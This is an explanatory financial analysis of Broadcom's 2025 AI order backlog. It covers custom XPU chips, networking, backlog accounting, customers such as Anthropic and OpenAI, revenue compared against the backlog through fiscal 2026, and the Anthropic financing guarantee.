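# Broadcom's 2025 AI order backlog and the demand for custom AI chips

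## What Broadcom sells and how an order becomes revenue

Broadcom Inc. is an American company that designs computer chips and sells software to large organizations. Much of its recent growth has come from AI chips, including chips it develops with a single customer for that customer's own AI work. Hock Tan, its chief executive, told investors in September 2025 that the company had a record backlog of $110 billion in orders it had yet to deliver. In December 2025 he said AI orders made up $73 billion of a larger total. The backlog is a stage between designing a chip and recording its sale in the company's accounts.

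### Three businesses

Broadcom's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to US securities regulators, lists two business segments, semiconductors and infrastructure software. Tan splits semiconductors into AI chips and other chips when he speaks to investors. In fiscal 2025, which ended on November 2, 2025, AI products brought in $20 billion, other chips about $17 billion and software $27 billion, according to AlphaStreet's *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

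The AI business sells custom accelerators and the networking parts that connect accelerators in a data center. The other chips go into phones, cable boxes, broadband modems, disk drives and factory equipment. Their sales have been sluggish, growing 2% from a year earlier in the last quarter of fiscal 2025, while AI sales grew 74%. The software is mainly VMware, which Broadcom bought in November 2023. VMware's programs let one physical server do the work of many, and companies use them to run private clouds in their own data centers. Broadcom also sells mainframe and security software.

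Broadcom (2026) has since reported that chips made up 70% of revenue in the quarter that ended on August 2, 2026, up from 57% a year earlier.

### How an XPU is made

Broadcom calls its custom AI accelerators XPUs. It designs each one with a single customer to do the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. XPUs are a type of application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip that serves one kind of task. The usual alternative is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a general-purpose AI chip available to any buyer, mainly from Nvidia. The longest-running XPU is Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), whose seventh generation is called Ironwood.

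The customer brings close knowledge of its own models. The first XPU from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is named Jalapeño. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware program, said in remarks published by DataCenterNews that his team had shaped the chip around its kernels (the small programs that carry out the core arithmetic), the movement of data in and out of memory, the networking, and the way the company serves its models to users. Tan argues that this effort is worthwhile because a custom chip can do in hardware what a GPU has to do in software.

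Broadcom turns the customer's architecture into a design that a factory can produce. This step, called physical design, involves placing billions of transistors on the silicon and routing the wires between them so that the chip runs at the intended speed. Broadcom also contributes circuits it has already used elsewhere, and Tom's Hardware attributes part of the company's speed to its heavy reuse of logic across customers' chips. On the September 2026 earnings call, transcribed in Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Tan began his list of Broadcom's strengths with SerDes, the circuits that convert data into very fast streams to send between chips and convert it back at the other end. He then listed chip-to-chip links, memory integration, and packaging.

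Packaging matters because an accelerator now combines several pieces of silicon, called dies. One package that Broadcom has announced holds four computing dies, a fifth die for input and output, and six modules of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast memory that sits beside the processor. In December 2025 Tan said Broadcom was building a plant in Singapore to bring some of its advanced packaging in-house, for security of supply as well as cost.

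The rest comes from suppliers. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, produced about 95% of the wafers that Broadcom bought from outside manufacturers in fiscal 2025, and Broadcom generally has no long-term capacity commitments from them. Memory makers supply the HBM. TSMC reportedly makes the silicon for Jalapeño, and Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, builds the server racks, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*.

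Broadcom includes the cost of memory in the price of an XPU, so part of its XPU revenue goes to memory makers. A larger share goes to suppliers when Broadcom sells a complete rack, because a rack contains more parts from other companies. Broadcom therefore earns less profit on a dollar of AI orders than on a dollar of software orders. A jump in orders can also partly reflect a switch from selling chips to selling racks.

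Estimates of development time depend on the starting point. Tom's Hardware gives one and a half to two years as typical for an ASIC designed from scratch. HotHardware gives two to three years for a high-performance chip, from concept to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. For Jalapeño, OpenAI counts nine months from initial design to tape-out, while the chip analysts Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring for the team, with design work starting in mid-2024 and tape-out in late 2025. The longer count is probably the better guide to how early a customer has to commit, since the customer needs a team before it can design anything. Broadcom was shipping the chip by the summer of 2026.

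### The network around the chips

Large AI models run on thousands of accelerators at once, which sit idle if data does not reach them in time. Much of this data passes through switches, chips that receive data on many ports and send each packet out through the right one. Broadcom builds its switches for Ethernet, an open standard that any manufacturer can use.

Accelerators inside a rack share memory and need a great deal of bandwidth between them. Engineers call connecting them scale-up. Tan said in September 2025 that Broadcom's Ethernet switches could join 512 accelerators, compared with 72 GPUs in a rack using NVLink, Nvidia's proprietary connection (AlphaStreet, *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). Copper wire carries the signals at this range, and Tan expects engineers to keep using it for as long as they can. Broadcom also sells PCI Express switches, which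 handle traffic among the components inside a computer.

Connecting racks to one another is called scale-out networking. "Leaf" switches connect the machines and "spine" switches connect the leaves, and each extra tier adds delay and uses power. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switch, launched in June 2025, handles about 102 terabits a second, twice as much as the 51.2-terabit switches common until then, so a large cluster can use two tiers instead of three. Many of these links run over optical fiber. Broadcom sells lasers that supply the light and digital signal processors (DSPs) that sit at each end of the link, where they prepare the outgoing electrical signal and clean up the incoming one.

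Some clusters are too large for a single site, and connecting several sites to form one cluster is known as scale-across. Broadcom sells the Jericho 4 router for this. Counterpoint Research says it links data centers around 100 kilometers apart, for clusters of more than 200,000 processors.

None of this equipment requires an XPU. Broadcom's *High Performance Ethernet* (2025), a set of technical slides, includes GPUs with their own Ethernet connections among the devices at the edge of the network. Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's chip business, said in September 2026 that even the hyperscalers (companies with very large data centers) that do not use its XPUs use Tomahawk 6. An order for switches is thus evidence that somebody is building AI data centers, but it gives little indication of whose accelerators they will use. The order may also come well before the accelerators are running.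 Tan said in December 2025 that customers were building their data center infrastructure ahead of deploying accelerators.

### From design work to revenue

An XPU order starts with a "design win", when a customer picks Broadcom in a competitive selection. Broadcom warns investors that a win does not guarantee sales, because the customer can delay or cancel its plans, buy from a competitor or use its own product. People also disagree about how much of the design work the big customers will eventually take over. During the design work, a customer may pay Broadcom under a non-recurring engineering contract. Broadcom recognizes most of that revenue as the work proceeds, in proportion to its costs, so some of it can appear in the accounts before any chip ships.

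Broadcom treats a prospect as a qualified customer once it places a production order. In September 2025 Tan told analysts that one prospect had "released production orders" and that Broadcom had therefore reclassified it. He declined to predict when others would follow, because some reach production surprisingly early and others are delayed. A customer order counts as a booking in the period when Broadcom accepts it. The backlog consists of accepted orders that Broadcom has not yet delivered.

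In December 2025, Tan said the lead time after an order was six months to a year, depending on the product. In that time, Broadcom has to obtain wafers and memory and have the chips packaged and tested. Some customers pay a fee for priority. The lead time also determines how far ahead customers need to order, so one that wants chips fifteen months from now can usually wait to place the order.

Broadcom records revenue from an order when it ships the chips and control passes to the customer or a distributor. For most of its products, this happens in Penang, Malaysia. At the end of fiscal 2025, customers took a little over a month on average to pay. Some AI customers have asked to lease racks or defer payment, which Broadcom lists among its risks. A chip may not be running yet when Broadcom records the revenue. Tan said in September 2026 that customers must first have a data center building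 ready, and that he considers possible delays when he gives a forecast.

Software contracts become revenue on a different schedule. If the customer cannot cancel at will, Broadcom recognizes the license part of the contract on delivery and the support part over the contract's life. If the customer can cancel at will, Broadcom recognizes the revenue evenly over the term. A company-wide backlog combines these contracts with chip orders that become revenue all at once.

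### Backlog and the figures close to it

One identity connects the stages:

closing backlog = opening backlog + bookings − revenue − cancellations

A hypothetical supplier starts a quarter with a $50 million order backlog. It books $30 million in new orders, ships $20 million, and loses $2 million to cancellations, so it ends the quarter with a $58 million backlog. An outsider who knows only the starting and ending backlogs and the revenue can calculate that bookings net of cancellations were $28 million, but cannot tell how much was booked and how much was canceled.

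If all $58 million is due within four quarters, that averages $14.5 million a quarter, less than the supplier has just shipped. Its sales need not fall, though, because customers still have time to order for the later quarters. Tan made the same point about the AI backlog when he described it as a minimum for revenue over the period, with more orders to come. "Minimum" is a little strong, because customers could cancel or postpone, and a chip that suits one customer is hard to sell to another if an order is cancelled.

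Backlog is easy to confuse with remaining performance obligations, an accounting measure of contracted revenue that a company has not yet recognized. Broadcom reported $33.3 billion of these obligations at November 2, 2025, a fraction of the backlog that Tan announced the next month. The measure excludes software and service contracts that the customer may end at will, and all contracts with an original term of a year or less. Because lead times are six months to a year, the second exclusion could remove a large share of chip orders, although Broadcom has not published a reconciliation of the two figures. The company expected to recognize about 35% of the $33.3 billion, or less than $12 billion, within twelve months, but it forecast revenue of $19.1 billion for the next quarter alone.

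A revenue forecast, or guidance, is management's estimate of what the company will ship in a period. It can include orders not yet received, and it leaves out orders due after that period. Broadcom warns that its guidance is "only an estimate" of what it believes it can achieve.

An agreement to work together may not include an order. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a collaboration with Broadcom on 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators. The racks are to be installed between the second half of 2026 and the end of 2029. (A gigawatt here measures computing capacity by the power the hardware draws.) When an analyst asked in December whether this was binding, Tan called it an agreement "to be aligned" on developing that capacity. He distinguished it from the XPU program with OpenAI, which he said would have "a committed element".

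### The fiscal calendar

Broadcom's fiscal year ends on the Sunday closest to October 31 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 began in November 2025. The dates below are based on Broadcom's published year-end and quarter-end dates and on thirteen-week quarters.

| Fiscal quarter | First day | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | May 5, 2025 | August 3, 2025 |
| Q4 2025 | August 4, 2025 | November 2, 2025 |
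| Q1 2026 | November 3, 2025 | February 1, 2026 |
| Q2 2026 | February 2, 2026 | May 3, 2026 |
| Q3 2026 | May 4, 2026 | August 2, 2026 |
| Q4 2026 | August 3, 2026 | November 1, 2026 |
| Q1 2027 | November 2, 2026 | January 31, 2027 |
| Q2 2027 | February 1, 2027 | May 2, 2027 |

On the September 4 and December 11, 2025 calls, Tan gave the backlog as of that day, roughly a month or more after the quarter had closed. Revenue figures stop at the quarter's end, so any calculation that combines the two is slightly inexact. On the December call, Tan also used "18 months" and "six quarters" interchangeably. Six quarters from November 3, 2025 end on May 2, 2027, but 18 months from the call end in June 2027.

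## What the $110 billion and $73 billion figures contain

### The two disclosures

On September 4, 2025, Tan told investors that Broadcom's company-wide backlog had reached $110 billion. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, asked how far into the future the orders ran and how they divided among AI, other chips and software. Tan did not answer the question about timing. According to AlphaStreet's transcript, he said Broadcom generally does not break up its backlog, but estimated that "perhaps fully 50% of it at least is semiconductors." He agreed with Rasgon that much more of the semiconductor part was AI than non-AI.

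Based on these remarks, chips accounted for at least $55 billion and software for at most $55 billion. AI orders must have exceeded $27.5 billion, half of the smallest possible chip total, and were probably well above that.

Tan said on December 11 that the total had risen to $162 billion. AI orders made up slightly more than $73 billion of that, for delivery over the next 18 months. The software backlog was also $73 billion, up from $49 billion a year earlier. Subtracting both from the total leaves about $16 billion for non-AI chips, a figure Tan did not give himself.

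The $16 billion remainder is plausible. Broadcom expected to sell about $4.1 billion of non-AI chips in the following quarter, so the remainder equals almost four quarters of sales at that rate. An analyst on the September call had put lead times for these chips at 30 to 40 weeks, or up to about three quarters. The calculation is approximate because the software figure is for November 2 and the other two are for December 11.

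| Part of the backlog | September 4, 2025 | December 11, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole company | $110 billion | $162 billion |
| AI chips and networking | More than $27.5 billion (derived) | $73 billion |
| Other chips | Not given | About $16 billion (derived) |
| Software | $55 billion or less (derived) | $73 billion (at November 2) |

The $110 billion covers everything Broadcom sells, including multi-year software contracts, while the $73 billion covers only AI hardware due by about the middle of 2027, so the difference between them does not mean that orders fell. The company-wide backlog grew by $52 billion, or 47%, in a little over three months. The AI backlog also grew, but Tan gave no September figure to measure the increase against.

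### Inside the $73 billion

Tan split the AI backlog into parts in December, when Harsh Kumar, an analyst at Piper Sandler, asked whether one customer was driving most of the growth. In AlphaStreet's transcript, Tan says that "maybe $20 billion of it is everything else" and that the rest is XPUs, which makes the XPU part about $53 billion. Switches account for more than $10 billion of the $20 billion, leaving less than $10 billion for lasers, DSPs, PCI Express switches and other parts.

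XPUs therefore made up about 73% of the AI backlog, compared with 65% of AI revenue in the quarter ended August 3, 2025. In September, Tan had predicted that networking would grow more slowly than XPUs in fiscal 2026 because a large new XPU customer was about to start taking deliveries.

That customer was Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. It ordered $10 billion of server racks containing Google's Ironwood TPUs in the quarter that ended in August 2025, and another $11 billion in the next quarter. Tan expected to deliver all of the first order in one quarter, probably the one from May to August 2026, and the second order late in 2026. A fifth XPU customer, which he did not name, placed a $1 billion order, also for delivery in late 2026. All three orders were due for delivery within the 18 months.

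Anthropic's orders include a good deal that Broadcom does not make. Tan called them a "system sale", in which Broadcom takes responsibility for the entire rack and certifies that it works. The Next Platform's *Broadcom Goes Wide With AI Systems And Takes On The ODMs* describes how the publication first assumed that only a piece of the $10 billion would go to Broadcom. It later confirmed that Broadcom would record all of it as revenue. (By June 2026 Broadcom had gone back to selling only chips.)

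Subtracting Anthropic's $21 billion and the fifth customer's $1 billion from the $53 billion leaves about $31 billion, which presumably came from the three customers that were already buying XPUs before September 2025. The Next Platform identifies them as Google, Meta and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

| Part of the AI backlog | Approximate value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first order | $10 billion | Stated by Tan |
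| Anthropic, second order | $11 billion | Stated by Tan |
| Fifth XPU customer | $1 billion | Stated by Tan |
| Three earlier XPU customers | $31 billion | Inferred |
| AI switches | More than $10 billion | Stated by Tan |
| Lasers, DSPs, PCI Express switches and other parts | Less than $10 billion | Inferred |

The $31 billion is an inference and could be off by several billion dollars. It assumes that Tan counted the full value of Anthropic's racks as XPUs. If he counted the networking parts in those racks under "everything else", the earlier customers' share would be larger, at about $35 billion if those parts made up a fifth of the $21 billion. The calculation also relies on "maybe $20 billion", a round number Tan mentioned in passing. He didn't give enough information to divide the $31 billion among the three companies.

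Even so, the backlog was clearly concentrated. Anthropic alone accounted for about 29% of the AI total and 40% of the XPU part.

### How people mistook Anthropic for OpenAI

In September, Tan described the $10 billion buyer as one of several prospects working with Broadcom on "their own AI accelerators", which seemed to fit OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI widely thought to be Broadcom's mystery $10 billion custom AI processor* treated the identification as a widespread rumor and suggested that the order could amount to several million processors. The headline of IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI and Broadcom in $10B deal to make custom AI chips* (2025), dated two days after the call, presented OpenAI as the buyer as a fact. The Next Platform also assumed the buyer was OpenAI and linked the order to a rumored OpenAI chip called Titan.

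OpenAI and Broadcom announced their 10-gigawatt collaboration on October 13. The same day, Kawwas, the head of Broadcom's chip business, appeared on CNBC with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Kawwas said he would love to take a $10 billion purchase order from his friend, but "he hasn't given me that PO yet", as quoted in Invezz's *Broadcom's mystery $10 billion customer isn't OpenAI* (2025). Most people took this to mean that OpenAI was not the mystery customer. The Next Platform thought the remark, read carefully, left the question open. In December, Tan named Anthropic as the customer.

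The mistake matters because an order from OpenAI would have meant that OpenAI's own chip was close to production in very large numbers. Anthropic, Broadcom's "fourth XPU customer," was instead buying a chip that Google had designed and was already using, rather than an accelerator of its own.

Some soon guessed that the fifth customer was OpenAI, too. Two analysts asked about it on the December call, and CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings* reported that Tan declined to say whether it was OpenAI. He said only that it was "a real customer" on a multiyear path to its own XPUs. Later statements do not settle the matter. In June 2026, Tan listed six customers: Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and two he did not name. OpenAI's chip was due to enter production in late 2026, and shipments to the two unnamed customers were due to begin at about the same time. The fifth customer's delivery date is consistent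 with OpenAI or either of the unnamed customers.

### Why OpenAI's 10 gigawatts were not an order

When OpenAI announced the collaboration, the two companies had signed a term sheet for the racks. A term sheet outlines the main points of a deal, usually before the parties negotiate a full contract. OpenAI also mentioned long-standing agreements to develop and supply the chips, but gave no order value. It said the deal involved no investment or stock, unlike its agreements with the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, according to Fortune (2025).

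In December, Tan described this as an agreement to be "aligned" on future capacity, which fits a term sheet. He also gave a later schedule than the announcement had, placing the 10 gigawatts in "more like" 2027, 2028 and 2029, and did not expect much in 2026. Most of the hardware would therefore have fallen outside the 18-month AI backlog even if OpenAI had already ordered all of it.

The $73 billion is also too small to include the whole agreement. The Next Platform estimated that 10 gigawatts would bring Broadcom about $160 billion to $200 billion over four years, more than twice the entire AI backlog.

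Part of the agreement had become firmer by June 2026. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Tan says Broadcom has "a contractual commitment to deploy" 1.3 of the agreement's 10 gigawatts for OpenAI in 2027. He does not give the commitment's dollar value, explain what would happen if the deployment were delayed, or describe the other 8.7 gigawatts as committed.

In September 2026 he repeated the 1.3-gigawatt figure for 2027. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* also reports his forecast that OpenAI would deploy more than 5 gigawatts of Jalapeño and its successor.

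### Why remaining performance obligations are so much smaller

Broadcom had $33.3 billion of remaining performance obligations at November 2, 2025, about a fifth of the $162 billion backlog that Tan announced the following month. The two measures have different scopes, and much of the difference could come from what the accounting measure excludes, so the gap does not necessarily mean that customers had not committed to the rest.

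edgar.tools' *Revenue from Contracts with Customers* reproduces the relevant note from the annual report in full. Besides contracts of a year or less and software or service contracts that customers can end at will, Broadcom leaves out royalties that depend on a licensee's sales or usage. The note also gives the reason for the software exclusion: Broadcom does not consider customers committed if they may terminate for convenience.

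A customer with a right to terminate for convenience can leave at any time without a substantive penalty and get back any unused prepaid fees. Broadcom accounts for such an arrangement as a series of daily contracts. A company that signs up for three years of VMware software on these terms may well stay for all three, but its future payments do not count as remaining performance obligations. Broadcom says customers generally do not exercise these rights, so it warns that the reported obligations are "not indicative of revenue for future periods."

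This effect can be estimated for software because the $73 billion software backlog and the $33.3 billion accounting measure are both for the end of the fiscal year. Even if the whole $33.3 billion were software, almost $40 billion of the software backlog, more than half, must consist of contracts that Broadcom excludes from the accounting measure. Customers can probably end many of these contracts at will. About 67% of Broadcom's contract liabilities, which are amounts it has billed before recognizing the revenue, related to contracts of this kind.

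For chips, the one-year rule probably matters more. Broadcom received Anthropic's first order between May and August 2025 and expected to deliver it about a year later, so the order was close to the cutoff. Some indirect evidence suggests that Broadcom left it out. Broadcom expected only about $11.7 billion of the $33.3 billion to become revenue within twelve months, and Anthropic's $10 billion order was due in that period. If the $11.7 billion had included that order, less than $2 billion would have remained for every other long-term commitment in both of Broadcom's businesses.

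A contract's length is a poor indicator of how firm it is. The measure excludes an eleven-month order even if the customer cannot cancel it, but includes a three-year commitment. The gap between $33.3 billion and $162 billion is therefore weak evidence that the orders are unreliable.

This is not evidence that the orders are reliable, either. The note does not give the cancellation terms of Broadcom's XPU orders. Elsewhere in the annual report, Broadcom warns of cancellations and delays, and says that some AI customers may lack the money to pay for the infrastructure they need. It adds that customers who agree to buy specific quantities do not always buy as much as Broadcom expects.

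### The software figures do not add up

Tan's statements about software are hard to reconcile with one another. In December he said that the software business had booked contracts worth more than $10.4 billion during the quarter that ended on November 2. Broadcom (2025) reported $6.9 billion of software revenue for the same quarter. Working backward from the closing backlog gives the backlog at the start of the quarter:

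$73 billion − $10.4 billion + $6.9 billion = $69.5 billion

But Tan said in September that at least half of the $110 billion was semiconductors, which would leave at most $55 billion for software. The difference is at least $14.5 billion.

Neither timing nor cancellations can explain the discrepancy. Tan spoke on September 4, a month after the quarter began on August 4, but the software backlog was growing, so accounting for the delay makes the discrepancy slightly larger. Cancellations would also make it larger, because the backlog would have had to start higher to end at $73 billion.

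Revenue timing is a more promising explanation, but it could explain only part of the gap. Broadcom recognizes some license revenue as soon as it delivers the software, even when the customer pays in installments. If the software backlog tracks what customers have yet to pay, subtracting revenue is the wrong way to update it. But even if nothing had left the backlog during the quarter, it would have started at $62.6 billion, well above $55 billion.

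Tan may have been wrong in September. He was answering an unexpected question and said "perhaps". If software was $69.5 billion, chips would have made up about 37% of the total instead of at least half.

The software backlog may also include something that the reported bookings do not. The full-year figures give this some support. The software backlog rose by $24 billion in fiscal 2025, while Broadcom recognized $27 billion of software revenue. If revenue reduces the backlog in the usual way, new contracts must have added about $51 billion. Tan reported software bookings of $8.4 billion in the third quarter and $10.4 billion in the fourth, which would leave about $32 billion for the first half of the year. Many new multiyear VMware contracts could explain such a strong first half, but so could a difference in what backlog and bookings count. Broadcom may also have changed what it included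 in the software backlog between September and December.

Broadcom does not define backlog in the annual report's business description, accounting policies or revenue note, and the text of the December earnings release contains no backlog figure. Tan gave the numbers on the calls without explaining how Broadcom treats renewals or contracts that customers can end at will.

The discrepancy also affects estimates of how quickly AI orders grew. Suppose non-AI chips accounted for about $15 billion of the backlog in September, close to the December remainder. If Tan's September remark was right, AI orders were at least $40 billion at that point and grew by at most $33 billion over the next three months. If software was instead $69.5 billion, AI orders were about $25 billion and grew by about $48 billion. The $73 billion figure is unaffected either way, because Tan stated it directly.

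## How the backlog compared with later revenue

### Expectations in December 2025

Broadcom expected to deliver its $73 billion of AI orders over six quarters. Spread evenly, that is about $12.2 billion a quarter, or $49 billion for the four quarters of fiscal 2026. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, did a similar calculation on the December call and asked Tan to confirm "$50-ish billion plus" for the year. In AlphaStreet's transcript, Tan confirms the backlog but not the annual figure. He told Arya not to treat $73 billion as the revenue for the six quarters, because he expected more orders to arrive in time to ship in that period.

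Spreading the backlog evenly still gave a figure far above Broadcom's previous expectations. Tan said that six months earlier, the company had expected AI revenue to grow 60% to 70% in fiscal 2026, to between $32 billion and $34 billion. He declined to give a new annual forecast. For the quarter then under way, he forecast $8.2 billion, a third less than the $12.2 billion quarterly average, so most of the backlog had to ship later.

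Broadcom's shares fell anyway. SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom’s stock falls despite another crushing earnings and revenue beat* (2025) reported a drop of more than 4% in after-hours trading in one passage and more than 6% in another. It linked the fall to Tan's remark that AI chips have a lower gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct product costs) and to a flat forecast for non-AI chips. The shares had already risen more than 75% that year.

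Daniel Newman of the research firm Futurum told SiliconANGLE that Broadcom had to keep AI revenue growing at 50% to 55% to support its share price. That meant growing from $20 billion to about $30 billion in fiscal 2026. The backlog already implied much more, so its size was probably not investors' main worry.

### AI revenue in fiscal 2026

| Fiscal quarter | AI revenue | Running total | Running total if $73 billion were spread evenly |
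|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | $8.4 billion | $8.4 billion | $12.2 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $10.8 billion | $19.2 billion | $24.3 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $16.7 billion | $35.9 billion | $36.5 billion |
| Q4 2026 | $21.7 billion (forecast) | $57.6 billion | $48.7 billion |

Through the first three quarters, total AI revenue was slightly below what it would have been if the backlog had been spread evenly. In September 2026, Tan forecast $21.7 billion for the fourth quarter, which would put the total above that level, at about $58 billion for the year. The quarter ended on November 1, but Broadcom will not report the result until December 9, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Revenue Climbs 103% to $115.8 Billion; Broadcom AI Revenue Jumps 221%* (2026). The forecast is probably close, since AI revenue slightly exceeded Broadcom's forecast in each of the three previous quarters.

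Broadcom forecast company-wide revenue of $34.8 billion for the fourth quarter, below analysts' average estimate of $35.03 billion, and its shares slipped almost 2%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026).

Two more quarters at $21.7 billion would bring the six-quarter total to about $101 billion, 38% more than the December 2025 backlog. The total would be higher if sales kept growing. On these numbers, Tan was right that $73 billion was a low estimate of revenue and that new orders would raise it.

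The comparison does not show what happened to the original orders, because Broadcom does not report revenue by order date. If customers took everything in the $73 billion backlog on time, orders placed after December 11 would account for about $28 billion of the $101 billion. If some customers canceled or postponed, newer orders would account for more of the same total. An order placed in January 2026 with a six-month lead time could have shipped in the third quarter alongside orders from the previous summer.

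On the June 2026 call, according to MarketBeat's transcript, JPMorgan analyst Harlan Sur said the market had spread the backlog "linearly over six quarters." He said backlog always falls more heavily in the first four quarters, and calculated that Broadcom would deliver 80% or more of the $73 billion within fiscal 2026.

Given Broadcom's lead times, Sur is probably right that in December 2025 the company had few orders for the last two quarters. But his 80% seems to be the year's expected revenue divided by the backlog, which counts newer orders as if they had been in the original backlog. Some of the largest original orders were also due fairly late, including Anthropic's $21 billion order, which was for delivery in the second half of fiscal 2026 or just after it.

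### Newer orders and the missing backlog figure

Broadcom booked more than $30 billion of AI orders in the second quarter of fiscal 2026 and shipped $10.8 billion, so orders were almost three times sales. Joe Moore of Morgan Stanley asked Tan why the gap was so wide.

Tan answered that customers had learned how far ahead they needed to plan. They had to secure wafers, memory and a building with a power supply, so they were ordering early and in large amounts. Many of the orders were not for immediate delivery, and he described some as "hope to have". He said Broadcom could now see demand into 2028, compared with 2027 three months earlier.

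When customers order earlier, a supplier's backlog grows even if its sales do not change. A supplier that ships $10 billion a quarter has a $40 billion backlog if its customers order a year ahead, and $80 billion if they order two years ahead. Part of the $30 billion therefore comes from earlier ordering, although Broadcom has not published the delivery dates that would show how much. For example, by June 2026 Broadcom had received an order from Meta with deliveries due to start in the second half of 2027, after the six quarters in Tan's December statement have ended.

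Sur also asked whether the AI backlog for the next six quarters, from May 2026 to the end of fiscal 2027, had reached "$200 billion or better". Tan gave revenue forecasts instead, saying that AI revenue in the second half of fiscal 2026 would be about double the first half's $19 billion and that fiscal 2027 would exceed $100 billion. The September forecast matches his second-half estimate almost exactly.

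Tan gave no updated AI backlog on either the June or the September call, and the published figures allow only a rough minimum. Adding the $30 billion of second-quarter bookings to the $73 billion backlog and subtracting all AI revenue from the first half of the year gives about $84 billion in early May 2026. Bookings between mid-December and the start of February would raise that figure, and cancellations would lower it.

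In September, Tan raised the outlook for fiscal 2027 to about $115 billion and added one of $230 billion for fiscal 2028. Expected revenue for the six quarters Sur named is about $153 billion, made up of $38 billion for the second half of fiscal 2026 and $115 billion for fiscal 2027. Sur's $200 billion therefore looks too high for orders deliverable in that period, because it would have to include at least $47 billion that Broadcom did not expect to ship in time.

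That could still happen, because customers want more than the $115 billion Broadcom plans to deliver, according to Tan's remarks in Statementdog's transcript. He also said Broadcom had secured the supply for both years' outlooks. CRN reported that some analysts on the call found the outlook conservative. Tan said he would raise the outlook if Broadcom could get more supply, although Amie Thuener, who became chief financial officer in June 2026, said Broadcom would not update it every quarter.

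### Racks, chips and gross margin

The investors who worried about margins in December 2025 did so because Tan had just described Anthropic's orders as a "system sale" of entire racks. Kirsten Spears, then the chief financial officer, said Broadcom would be "passing through" the cost of more components it did not make, as it already did with the memory on XPUs. She expected gross margin to fall as a percentage of revenue but rise in dollars in the second half of fiscal 2026. When Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein asked whether the company-wide gross margin, then 77.9%, could drop below 70%, Spears did not give a number.

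In March 2026 Broadcom denied that the effect would be large. In June, Ross Seymore of Deutsche Bank asked whether the question of racks and chips was settled. "No rack. It's all chips," Tan replied, and Spears added that the company was "in the chip business only".

Gross margin fell even without the racks. It was 77.1% in the second quarter and 75% in the third, and Broadcom forecast about 73% for the fourth. Spears said in June that the decline reflected only a shift in sales toward chips and away from software, which has a gross margin above 90%, and not a structural change in chip margins.

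The third-quarter results support that explanation only in part. Chips rose from 68% to 70% of revenue, which alone would lower the company-wide margin by about 0.6 percentage points, but the margin fell by 2.1 points. Most of the decline came from the chip business, whose gross margin fell from about 70% to 67%. XPUs grew from a little over 60% of AI revenue to 73% in the same quarter, and Spears had said that they earn less than networking parts. Thuener also pointed to the growing amount of memory in each XPU, so the pass-through costs that had worried investors came from memory on the chips rather than from racks.

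Operating margin, which also subtracts research and administrative costs, rose from 66.2% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025 to 67.9% in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, because revenue grew much faster than those costs. Spears had expected it to "come down a bit." Broadcom forecast 66% for the fourth quarter.

The change from racks to chips leaves the value of Anthropic's orders unclear. The $10 billion and $11 billion were prices for complete racks. If Broadcom supplies only the chips, it should record less revenue unless Anthropic also ordered more chips or paid more for them. Tan did not restate either order on the June or September call.

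The third-quarter results suggest that at least the first Anthropic order was reduced, delayed or both. XPU revenue from May to August 2026, probably the quarter in which Tan had planned to deliver all $10 billion, was about $12.2 billion, up from roughly $6.5 billion in the quarter before. A full $10 billion from Anthropic would have left about $2.2 billion for all other XPU customers, including Google, to which Broadcom was shipping Ironwood "in high volume". If the order was reduced, part of the $73 billion never became revenue, and newer orders contributed more than $28 billion to the six-quarter total.

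### The financing platform

Broadcom also changed how Anthropic pays. On June 9, 2026, it announced the AI XPV Platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to fund computing capacity for AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI through 2028 (Broadcom, 2026). The first $35 billion was for about a gigawatt of Anthropic's capacity.

张 reports in *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？* that an Apollo company, Atlas SP Partners, set up a separate legal entity that buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. The entity repays its lenders with Anthropic's rent. This lets Broadcom sell the chips without lending Anthropic the money itself.

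| Layer | Amount | Return to investors | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior notes sold to banks | About $5.7 billion (derived) | One percentage point above US government debt | Yes |
| Senior notes sold to institutions | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| Junior notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | Not given | No |

The amount for the banks is the $35 billion minus the other layers. 张 gives $600 million, which would leave the total about $5 billion short.

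Broadcom has to pay only if Anthropic fails to pay and selling the chips does not raise enough to repay the senior lenders. The notes are due to be paid off within five years, so Broadcom's exposure shrinks over time. An analyst on the September call, citing Broadcom's quarterly filing, put the maximum exposure at about $29 billion, and Thuener said the figure still held. That is 83% of the tranche and more than the $24 billion of cash Broadcom had in August.

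Broadcom was slow to make its role clear. When Tom O'Malley of Barclays asked on June 3 about Broadcom chips serving as a backstop for an Anthropic deal, Tan rejected the description and said Broadcom was providing the computing capacity. Campbell and Pau write in *Inside Broadcom’s Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips* that the announcement six days later did not spell out Broadcom's part either, and they call the guarantee "a risky move" to increase demand. By September, Thuener was describing such guarantees as "modest" and low-risk. The rating agency S&P Global expected the Anthropic guarantee to have a mildly negative effect on Broadcom's credit.

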